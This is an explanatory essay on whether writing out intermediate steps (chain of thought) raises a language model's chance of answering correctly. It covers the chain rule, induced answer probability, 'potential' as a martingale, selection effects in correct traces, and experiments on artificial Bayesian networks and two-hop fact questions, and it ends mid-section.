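# Do written intermediate steps reliably raise the probability that a language model answers correctly?

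## How a language model uses what it has already written

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It can answer a question immediately, or it can write out some working first, which researchers call chain of thought. Chain of thought makes a correct answer much more likely on many questions, especially in mathematics. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested a small open model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. The model got 9% of them right when it had to answer immediately and 85% when it wrote its steps first.

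It is a little odd that written steps can improve a model's answers, since the steps come from the same model that gave the wrong answers, and nobody adds any information between the question and the reply. The explanation has to start with how such a model writes.

### Tokens, forward passes and the chain rule

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the whole text so far and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks the next token either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). It then adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this process to produce both the intermediate steps and the answer.

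The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities. Mathematicians call this the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on all the tokens to its left and on none to its right. The important consequence, according to *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), is that the model generates text in the order it appears on the page.

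*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model has to work out how many golf balls are blue. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, answered 8 when it had to reply directly. When it wrote out steps, it first stated that there were 8 golf balls, then that half of those were blue, and answered 4. By the time it had to produce the 4, the 8 was already part of its input, so it only had to halve that number. When it replied directly, it had to get from 16 to 4 without a written intermediate result, in a forward pass with a fixed amount of computation.

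The same mechanism applies to mistakes. Suppose the network gives "8" a probability of 0.9 as the number of golf balls, but the random draw selects "6". Every later prediction then conditions on the 6.

### Two probabilities of a correct answer

Call the question x, the correct answer y, and the trace z, meaning whatever tokens the model writes between the two. The direct-answer probability is the chance that the model gives y if it must answer at once. If the model writes a trace first, its chance of being right depends on which trace it happens to write, so one has to add up over all of them:

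P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over all traces z

The first factor is the chance of writing that particular trace, and the second is the chance of answering correctly once the trace is written. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, describe the result as a distribution that the model induces, hence the name "induced answer probability". They distinguish it from the probability of answering without thinking, although both are often written P(y | x).

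Summing over z need not give back the original P(y | x). The law of total probability would require it to if both quantities described the same event, but P(y | x) is the chance that y comes straight after the question, while the sum is the chance that y comes after the question and some working. The network computes separate probabilities for these different texts.

Suppose a model working on the juggler question writes the right number of golf balls 90% of the time. It answers correctly 95% of the time after writing the right number, but only 5% of the time after writing a wrong one. Traces with the right number contribute 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the induced answer probability, and the others contribute 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, for a total of 0.86. If the same model is correct 30% of the time when it answers at once, writing the step nearly triples its chance of answering correctly.

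Writing the step can help even if the model often gets it wrong. With the other figures unchanged, the two probabilities are equal when the model writes the right intermediate number about 28% of the time. Below that, the model is more likely to be correct if it answers directly. At 20%, for example, the induced answer probability is 0.23.

Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible traces of 200 tokens, an ordinary length for a word problem. Researchers instead sample answers from the model and count how often they are right. Strictly, accuracy over a benchmark estimates the average induced probability only if the model draws its tokens at random, and many experiments use greedy decoding, which follows a single trace per question. The difference seems to be small. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning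 reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared the two methods on competition mathematics for five models, and the measured gains from chain of thought changed by less than a point.

The direct-answer probability is the harder of the two to measure, because models told to give only the answer often write out their working anyway. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models never to show any working, and a third of the replies were still long. To force a direct answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long replies to answer-only requests were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers. The long "direct" answers therefore already included most of the benefit that the comparison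 was meant to measure.

The extreme case was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On MATH-500, chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points over direct answers it was asked to give, and by 16.0 points over direct answers it was forced to give. Only four of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues looked up had constrained the direct answer at all. For models that reason without being asked, a small published gain may therefore be a poor measure of the gap between the two probabilities.

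### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Work on written rationales for mathematical word problems goes back to at least 2017. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out the intermediate states of a calculation, such as the carried digits in a long addition. This method, called a scratchpad, is the direct precursor of chain of thought. Models trained with a scratchpad on sums of up to eight digits could solve some with nine and ten digits, while models trained without one solved none. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% for a large model with four examples in its prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a smaller model with special training. But when Nye and colleagues had only 374 real Python problems to train on, the model that traced a program line by line before predicting its output got 5% right, compared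 with 10% for the model that predicted the output directly.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models could write intermediate steps without extra training. They put eight example questions in the prompt, with the solution steps written into each answer, and the model imitated the pattern. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. On problems that take a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the steps. Small models got slightly worse because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the benefit appears only at around 100 billion parameters. That threshold no longer holds, since the model that gained 76 points in the 2026 test by Mehrafarin and Konstas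 has 8 billion.

Their 2022 baseline was also probably close to a true direct answer, despite the measurement problem described above. Its prompt contained eight questions with bare answers, and Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%.

Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples as well. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then gave it back the question and its own text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". This carries out the sum over traces explicitly, one trace at a time. The accuracy of one version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a test of common sense.

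Reasoning models came next, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. Developers train these models to write a long trace before they answer, whether or not the user asks for one. They usually do this with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. According to Ariel and colleagues, by November 2026 users could no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers.

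### What happens when the steps come after the answer

None of this shows that the model uses its steps. Perhaps the worked examples in the prompt simply bring relevant knowledge to the fore, or perhaps the extra tokens help by giving the network more time. Wei and colleagues tested these possibilities by changing what the example answers contained. In one version the same steps came after the answer. In another the steps gave way to a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation that solves the problem. A third version kept the equation and dropped the words. Wei and colleagues ran the full set on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, with these results (percentage correct):

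| What the model writes | GSM8K | Easier word problems (MAWPS) | Joining last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |

In the letter task, the model must join the last letters of a first name and a surname. In the coin task, it must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each either flipped it or left it alone. Guessing here gives 50% accuracy.

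Comparing the second and third rows directly tests whether the order of steps and answer matters. Both prompts contain the same reasoning, so if it helped only by helping the model recall knowledge, some of the benefit should remain when the answer comes first. None does on these four tasks. This is consistent with the chain rule, since a model that answers first has no steps of its own in the input when it chooses the answer, and the steps it writes afterward can't change that choice.

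The dots did not improve accuracy either, so Wei and colleagues inferred that extra computation alone does not explain the gain from written steps. That inference is justified only for a model that has not been trained to use dots, and other researchers have since trained models to compute over empty tokens.

The equations helped on the easier word problems, where the equation follows almost directly from the wording, but did not help on GSM8K. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. Prompted for only an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6, but when it reasoned in words, it worked out 5 points for the second period and correctly answered 9. An equation can be a good trace, but P(z | x), the probability that the model writes a given trace for the question, was low for the right equation.

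LaMDA was a weak model that gained only about eight points on GSM8K, and the examples in the letter and coin tasks largely gave the procedure. A recent repeat by Yu and colleagues is more convincing. They hid a few numbers in a long passage of filler and asked for the value of a formula that used them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small modern model, got 91.8% right when it wrote its steps first and 29.4% when it wrote its answer first.

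Yu and colleagues also tried diffusion language models, which start with a reply made up of blanks and can fill them in any order. Such a model can place the answer at the top of the reply and still fill it in last. LLaDA, one of these models, lost much less accuracy in the answer-first format, falling from 69.0% to 57.3%. When the researchers forced it to fill in the blanks from left to right, its accuracy fell further, from 64.0% to 47.2%.

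Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, intervened more narrowly. On a multiple-choice arithmetic task, they prevented diffusion models from fixing the answer token until about halfway through the process. For comparison, they held back one token of the reasoning for just as long. Accuracy was 69.7% with the answer delayed and 55.8% with the reasoning token delayed for one model, and delaying the answer gave an advantage of a little over two points for two others. This suggests that accuracy depends on how much of the working exists when the model fixes its answer, regardless of where the answer appears in the text.

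A model can use what it has written, but that doesn't mean writing always helps. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), a trace is useful only when answering directly is harder for the model than writing the trace and then answering from it. The invented juggler figures meet this condition, but plenty of real questions may not. Across the 25 tasks that Mehrafarin and Konstas tried, chain of thought raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for one model and from 52% to 77% for the other. Results on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 87 points on multi-step arithmetic to a loss of 10 on recommending films. The remaining question is when the induced answer probability is higher than the direct one, and how dependable the margin is.

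## What it means for a written step to raise the probability of a correct answer

The induced answer probability covers a whole trace, from the question to the final answer. To see what a single step contributes, one needs the same quantity partway through, which Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call the potential. Take a question and the first part of a trace, and let the model continue freely from there. The potential is the chance that it ends with the correct answer:

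pot(z₁ … zₜ) = P(final answer is y | x, z₁ … zₜ)

Before the model has written anything, the potential equals the induced answer probability. After the model writes its final answer, the potential is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Nobody can compute the potential exactly, because there are too many possible completions to sum over. Bachmann and colleagues estimated it by having the model complete each partial trace 128 times and counting the correct answers, so 32 correct completions would give a potential of 0.25. They capped each trace at 32,000 tokens, including the part already written, so that a longer start did not give the model more tokens in total. With 128 completions, the standard error is at most 4.4 percentage points. Measuring 20 points along a trace of 10,000 tokens this way means generating about 13 million tokens. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and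 colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, sampled 16 completions after every 16 tokens, which takes less compute per point but gives noisier estimates.

The potential differs from the chance that the model would be right if it had to answer immediately. A model partway through a calculation may be on course to reach the answer but unable to give it yet. In about 30% of the failures that *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) describes, a model that had to answer early gave an intermediate result, such as a partial sum.

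### Why the average potential stays the same

In the juggler example, the model starts with a potential of 0.86. Writing the number of golf balls raises it to 0.95 if the number is right and lowers it to 0.05 if the number is wrong. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is still 0.86.

This is true of every step that a model samples for itself. For any partial trace z,

pot(z) = Σ P(c | x, z) × pot(z, c), summed over all possible next tokens c

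The model must pick some next token after z, and the right-hand side groups the possible continuations by that token. Both sides describe the same event, so the law of total probability applies here. Repeating the argument token by token extends it to whole steps and whole traces.

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) explains it as a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next bet equal the current holdings. The same fact is routine in reinforcement learning, where a token's advantage is the amount by which it raises the expected reward. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves in one line that the tokens a language model samples for itself have an average advantage of zero.

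The rule applies to the potential, not to how confident the model sounds. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model rate the confidence that models expressed at the start and end of their reasoning, on questions such as forecasts and reviews of academic papers. The expressed opinions tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A rational reasoner's opinions would not drift predictably, and neither does the potential, because it satisfies the rule by definition.

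So a model can't raise its average potential, its chance of being right if it continues freely, by writing more. Chain of thought can still raise accuracy a lot, because the gain comes from writing steps at all instead of answering at once. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports how often a model was right when researchers stopped it partway and made it answer. It got 1.5% right with only the question, 14% after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% after the full trace. If it had continued freely from any of those points, it would have been right 56% of the time on average. The accuracy of stopping therefore rose along the trace until it matched the potential, which stayed level on average.

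Sometimes a model does better to stop writing steps and answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) looks at 379 traces from a small reasoning model, each at the first checkpoint where an immediate answer would have been correct. Letting the model continue from there lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average. But finding those checkpoints requires knowing the correct answer, so someone asking a real question cannot gain the 3.6 points by stopping the model there.

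### What changes among traces that end correctly

The other way to get an average gain is to select among traces. Suppose a partial trace has a potential of 0.4, and the next step is a fork that leads with equal chance to 0.7 or to 0.1. The average after the fork is still 0.4. Now let the model go through this fork 1,000 times and sort the traces by how they end:

| | All traces | Traces that end correctly | Traces that end wrongly |
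|---|---|---|---|
| Fork leads to 0.7 | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Fork leads to 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Average potential after the fork | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Among the 400 traces that end correctly, the average potential rose from 0.4 to 0.625 because most of them went through the better branch. The model's choice of branch was effectively random, with equal odds, so the rise does not reflect any skill in choosing.

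This explains the main theoretical result of Bachmann and colleagues. Their Proposition 1 says that among traces that end correctly, the expected potential never falls from one token to the next. They take this to reflect the intuition that chain of thought accumulates evidence, with every token on average pushing the model toward the solution. The proposition is true, but selection is enough to produce it. If the potential is p before a step, its average afterward among the traces that end correctly is

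p + (variance of the potential after the step) / p

In the example the variance is 0.09, so the average is 0.4 + 0.09/0.4 = 0.625. The average rises whenever the step makes any difference to the outcome, for better or worse. The published proof averages over tokens as they occur in correct runs. Averaging the same expression over tokens as the model samples them gives exactly p. Similarly, the holdings of people who leave a fair casino with a profit grew on average, but this isn't evidence that the bets favored them.

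Wrong traces show the reverse, and the average in the last column of the table falls to 0.25. *Re²* (2026) reports such a fall in real models. For most wrong responses, completions were already significantly less accurate when the model continued from the first 20% of the response. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of recovering from poor early reasoning. Selecting only wrong responses guarantees some fall, so the fall alone does not support that explanation. Its timing is more informative, because the probability of a correct answer could in principle hold steady until the last line of a wrong trace.

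Proposition 1 is about averages, so it also allows the probability of a correct answer to fall during an individual trace and then recover. In the example, 50 of the 400 correct traces dropped from 0.4 to 0.1 at the fork and recovered later. The proposition does not imply that any single curve will rise steadily, although Bachmann and colleagues describe the erratic curves they measured as "going against the theoretical result".

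The curves can only be so erratic. The squared changes in potential along a trace that starts at p add up, on average, to p(1 − p). This is a standard identity, which *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) applies to robot control. For p = 0.4 the total is 0.24. A 30-point swing contributes 0.09, so traces that start there must average fewer than three such swings.

Selection is useful when we can tell the better branch from the worse one. Sampling the fork twice and keeping the branch with the higher potential would raise the average from 0.4 to 0.55. Bachmann and colleagues did something similar with real traces. They sampled several candidates for the next chunk of text, kept the one with the highest potential, and repeated this until the answer appeared. The potential rose almost steadily along the resulting traces. They treat the method as a proof of concept, since it takes a great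 deal of computation and measuring the potential requires knowing the correct answer.

When the correct answer is unknown, one needs a substitute signal, such as the agreement between traces used in majority voting. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut traces partway, regenerated the rest, and gave more weight to answers that reappeared. Across five reasoning models and four benchmarks, this method matched the best accuracy of majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. However, Bachmann and colleagues found that correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, because models can settle on a wrong answer very early.

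A model's growing certainty is also an unreliable measure of whether a step helps. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* and found that when base models became more certain of an answer, the correct answer did not reliably become more probable. The two were generally more closely linked after further training.

### Potential along real traces

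Bachmann and colleagues measured potential mainly on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They tested six models on the 30 problems from 2024, sampling 128 responses per problem. Two of the models, from the Qwen3 family, were reasoning models. The researchers kept only the responses that ended correctly, and only problems that the model did not always solve. They then divided each trace into 20 parts and looked for four patterns:

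- An insight is a rise of at least 40 points in one part, not counting the last two parts.
- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, which may be spread over several parts.
- A late spike means that the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point.
- A monotonic trace never falls by more than 10 points from one part to the next.

The table gives the percentage of correct traces that showed each pattern.

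| Model | Reasoning model | Insights | Tangents | Late spikes | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 40 | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 62 | 9.5 | 14 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 46 | 33 | 6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 37 | 40 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 55 | 41 | 10 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36 | 18 | 0 | 36 |

In the insights column, between 36% and 62% of the traces gained 40 percentage points or more in a single part. The probability of a correct answer has to reach 1 eventually in any correct trace on a hard problem, but a trace that started at 0.1 and climbed evenly would gain only 4.5 points in each part. The large gains suggest that much of the difficulty lies in a few steps.

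A human would also recognize some of these steps as important. In one problem, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the smallest sphere that would hold any box with a given surface area and volume. It first tried a standard inequality that gives too loose a bound here, and the potential dropped sharply. The potential recovered when the model wrote that two sides of the box could be equal, and rose again when it found a root of the resulting cubic equation.

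Other jumps are harder to explain. One AIME problem asks how long a walk takes, including a coffee stop, given the total times at two other speeds. When a small Qwen2.5 model set up the equations and solved for the walking speed, which looks like the hard part, its potential barely changed. Most of the rise came when it substituted the speed into an equation to find the length of the coffee stop. In another trace, the word "corresponding" produced a large jump. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the word led the model to write down actual values, because without it the model went on with unnecessary calculations and got the values wrong.

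Potential therefore measures how unreliable the model would have been at a step, which may have little to do with how hard the step looks. It also doesn't measure whether the step is necessary. A model that always gets a long multiplication right gains no potential by writing it out, but may fail if it has to skip the multiplication. In the juggler example, writing the correct 8 adds only 9 points of potential, although the model does far worse when it has to answer without this step.

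The study's text says that only half of the traces are monotonic, but its table, which is more reliable, gives 15% to 45%, with an average of 28% across the six models. Measurement noise probably lowers these figures. Even if the true potential stayed at 0.5 throughout a trace, sampling error with 128 completions would more often than not produce at least one apparent fall of more than 10 points.

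The text also says that reasoning models produce more tangents, and links this to overthinking. On AIME this holds within the Qwen family, but the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, had tangents in 33% and 40% of their traces, compared with 18% for Qwen3-32B. Results on the easier MATH-500 problems fit the claim better, with tangents in 35% and 40% of the reasoning models' traces and in 11% to 23% of the others. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the traces were steadier, with 42% to 73% of them monotonic for the three models tested.

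Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, which tracks all the candidate answers and records which one is most probable. In some correct traces, the right answer is the most probable from beginning to end. In others, a wrong answer is ahead at first and later steps correct this, or the right answer starts ahead, falls behind and then regains its lead. Models with about the same accuracy could have quite different mixtures of these paths, so a benchmark score shows little about how a model reached its answers.

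### Lucky guesses and pass@k

In a late spike, the model's chance of success stays below 5% for almost the entire trace, and then it gives the correct answer. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all such cases to guessing. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace that made no progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, but wrote that its reasoning did not support this number.

The share of late spikes was 14% and 20% for the two Qwen2.5 models on AIME, but less than 2% for every model on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the share was 18% to 19% for the two models tested. The researchers raised the threshold to 25% for this set because random guessing already reaches that level.

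Guessing can substantially raise pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers often use pass@k with a large k to test whether a model can solve a problem at all, but one lucky answer earns full credit regardless of the reasoning behind it. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the answer has a 72% chance of getting it at least once in 128 attempts. When Bachmann and colleagues discounted answers with a late spike on the 2025 AIME problems, pass@k fell markedly for both Qwen2.5 models.

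The correction is a bit crude, because a late spike can also occur when a model reasons well and then correctly does a final calculation it usually gets wrong. Still, a high pass@k on a test with short answers is weak evidence that the model can reach the solution by reasoning.

### Steps from a stronger model

The average potential stays constant only if the model samples its own steps. Text from another source can raise it. Suppose a weak model has a good idea only 1% of the time, and its potential is 0.8 with the idea and 0.02 without it. Its potential at the start is just under 0.03, but rises to 0.8 if somebody writes the idea into its trace.

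Bachmann and colleagues tested this by giving weaker models the first part of a stronger model's trace. Qwen3-0.6B received partial traces from the larger Qwen3-32B and from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Two Qwen2.5 models received the beginning of a clean written solution by Qwen3-235B. In each case accuracy rose quickly, and the first 20% of the trace was enough for the weaker model to solve problems it had previously failed. Traces from the same model family worked better, but the quite different ones from GPT-OSS-20B also helped.

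The borrowed text may help simply because it contains the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by cutting traces from three stronger models into ten segments and giving four weaker models more and more of them. When a weaker model had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of its first successes came only after the correct answer had appeared in the borrowed text, so it was mostly copying. When it could continue reasoning, 88% of its first successes came before the answer had appeared.

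That second figure overstates how much the borrowed steps helped, because the weaker models could solve between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems on their own. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at problems the weaker model could not solve without help. They found 494 partial traces, again cut off before the answer appeared, that led to a first success. About half supplied a general approach, such as a useful way to split the problem into cases, and about half supplied intermediate results. Both kinds of help seem to get a weaker model past a step it would rarely have managed alone.

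### Why a perfect predictor would gain nothing

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a short hidden thought after every token of ordinary web text. The training rewarded thoughts that made the following text more probable. They remark that, in principle, this offers no advantage over an optimal language model, one that already assigns the right probability to every text.

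A thought adds no information about what comes next, because the model produces it from only the text so far and some random draws. A perfect predictor would already have used all the information in that text, so its immediate prediction would equal the average of its predictions after thinking. The sum over traces from the previous section would then equal the direct-answer probability.

The remark applies to hidden thoughts that help predict one fixed continuation, and it does not quite carry over to a model that perfectly imitates human writing. People who show their working are presumably right more often than people who answer immediately, and a perfect imitator would reproduce that difference.

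Real models are far from perfect predictors, and the hidden thoughts helped. Without training on either test, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% accuracy on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions. The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict.

The gain from chain of thought therefore measures the inconsistency between a model's immediate answers and the answers its own sampled steps imply. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, for example, the model was right 1.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 56% of the time after writing. There is no mathematical guarantee that the steps will improve accuracy, and Mehrafarin and Konstas found that they reduced it on film recommendations. When steps do help, there are two main explanations: they may link facts that the model learned separately, or they may give it room for calculations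 too long for a single forward pass.

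## The view that steps connect facts learned separately

The structure of the training text may explain why a model's immediate answers disagree with the answers its own steps imply. A document usually covers a few closely related topics, so a model sees some things together very often and others almost never. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that this local structure makes steps useful. A model can accurately estimate the connection between two things it has often seen together. For other pairs, it does better to go through intermediate things, using only connections it knows well.

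Suppose a model is asked about the climate of France's capital. Many texts say that Paris is the capital of France, and many describe the weather in Paris, but few discuss the climate of "France's capital" without naming the city. A model that has to answer immediately must therefore make a connection that is rare in its training text. If it writes "Paris" first, it needs only two connections that are both common there.

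This view would explain how steps can help when nobody adds any information, because the training text already contained the information in pieces. Learning this way would also be efficient. A hundred things form 4,950 pairs, and no body of text covers them all well, but if 100 or so direct links connect the things, a model that knows the links can work out many of the other pairs. The view can be tested, because it predicts that steps should help with pairs that rarely appear together, add little for pairs that often do, and help only if they are relevant.

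### A chain of three variables

Take three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C. B matches A with probability 0.9, C matches B with probability 0.9, and A affects C only through B. Then C matches A if both links hold or both fail:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose the training text shows A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A model with no evidence about A and C together would directly estimate a 0.5 probability that they match. Its estimates for the two links are probably slightly off too, so suppose it estimates 0.86 for each instead of the true 0.9. Chaining those estimates gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.76. The true probability that A and C match is 0.82, so the chained estimate is off by 0.06 and the direct estimate by 0.32.

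This is the sum over traces again, with the value of B as the trace:

P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) × P(C | B), summed over the values of B

If "C matches A" counts as the correct answer, 0.5 is the direct-answer probability and 0.76 is the induced answer probability.

### The reasoning-gap theorem

Prystawski and colleagues prove that chaining beats direct estimation for a chain of any length, and they call the difference a reasoning gap. In their setting, each variable depends directly only on the one before it, and the training data shows only neighboring pairs. The learner is an idealized one. It considers every possible probability distribution q and picks the one that minimizes

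R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when q gives a low probability to outcomes that the other distribution produces often. The distribution p describes the training data, and u gives every sequence the same probability. The first term therefore rewards fitting the data, and the second discourages certainty.

The theorem concerns any two variables that are not neighbors. It states that the estimate from chaining, averaged over the sampled intermediate values, has a smaller squared error than the direct estimate. The proof works out what the learner believes about each kind of pair. For neighbors, both penalties apply, and the best compromise is a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess. For other pairs the training data contains nothing, so only the second penalty applies and the learner guesses uniformly. Chaining the mixtures gives another mixture:

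chained estimate = w × (true probability) + (1 − w) × (uniform guess)

Here w is the product of the individual links' weights on the truth. The chained estimate's error is therefore 1 − w times that of the direct estimate. In the example, each link has a weight of 0.9, so w is 0.81 and the error shrinks to 19% of 0.32, the 0.06 found above.

The proof also requires that a uniform distribution over one variable lead to a uniform distribution over the next, a condition called double stochasticity. Without it, the uniform guess can happen to be exactly right while the chained estimate is slightly off. Even with it, the two methods tie if the true probability is uniform.

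The gap also depends on the length of the chain. If ten links always hold and each is learned with a weight of 0.9, the chained estimate is 0.67 when the truth is 1, which is only slightly better than 0.5.

This proof relies mainly on the assumption that the learner can only guess uniformly for pairs it hasn't seen. A neural network might generalize from the links and get such pairs right without intermediate steps. The theorem also assumes that the learner is given the correct intermediate variables in the correct order, so it doesn't show that a model would find useful steps by itself. Experiments would have to test whether a model can do either.

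### The experiment with artificial worlds

Prystawski and colleagues generated 100 Bayesian networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and 100 random links between them. In a Bayesian network, the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The researchers favored nearly deterministic links and kept the 10 networks in which distant variables carried the most information about each other. For each of these networks, they trained a small GPT-2-style model, with 33 million parameters, from scratch on a million samples. Each sample starts with the name of its final variable, followed by lines such as "X42=1" in random order.

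In each network they chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables that were not neighbors, and made sure that no sample contained both members of a pair. They then had the model estimate the probability of one given the other in four ways:

- Direct: the model gives the probability immediately.
- Scaffolded: the researchers supply the right intermediate variables in order, and the model fills in their values.
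- Free: the model chooses its own intermediate variables and carries on until it reaches the target.
- Irrelevant steps: the model fills in the values of as many variables as in the scaffold, but none of the useful ones.

Results for the methods with steps are averages over 10 traces. The training data also varied, as the table shows. A trace "separates" the first variable from the target if, given the values in the trace, the first variable carries no further information about the target.

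| Training data | What each sample contains | Do steps help with unseen pairs? | Free traces that separate the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A variable and others near it in the network | Yes | 71% |
| Wrong local | Variables that are close together in a different network | No | 34% |
| Fully observed | Almost all the variables | Not substantially | 69% |

All three predictions held. When models were trained on local data, scaffolded and free steps both led to significantly smaller errors than direct answers, while irrelevant steps did about as badly as no steps. For strongly related pairs that the local data included, direct answers were nearly perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.052 to 0.056 after training on wrong-local data. Free steps were about as accurate as scaffolded ones, even though 29% of the free traces did not fully separate the pair, so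 a model trained on local data finds useful steps by itself.

With free steps, a model needed about 200 million tokens of local data to reach its best accuracy. A model that answered directly needed about 650 million tokens to reach the same accuracy, even though it trained on full samples that included the held-out pairs. With more training, direct answers could exceed that accuracy.

The trained networks, however, did not behave exactly like the idealized learner. Prystawski and colleagues report that models fall back on a variable's overall frequency when they fail to predict an unseen pair. This fits the results for networks trained on wrong-local data, whose direct answers had a mean squared distance of 0.02 to 0.03 from those frequencies. For networks trained on local data, the distance was about 0.115, nearly as large as with free or scaffolded steps. The direct answers of these networks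 therefore did depend on the variable they were given, but were less accurate than their answers with steps.

The accuracy of the estimates also depends on averaging over traces. With only one or two traces, estimates made with either useful kind of step had larger errors than direct answers. In the three-variable example, a single trace leads to an estimate near 0.9 or near 0.1, never 0.82, so it is a noisy estimate of the probability. This matters less for a model that answers questions, because a model that writes one trace and then samples an answer is still right as often as the average over traces implies.

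### Two-hop questions in real language models

A language model's training text is so large that it is hard to check whether two facts ever appeared together in it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two hops, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

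They fine-tuned (trained further) four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the data included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The models then recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote steps, but without steps their accuracy was at chance. In the two models where this could be measured, the right city was hardly more probable than a random city from the other answers.

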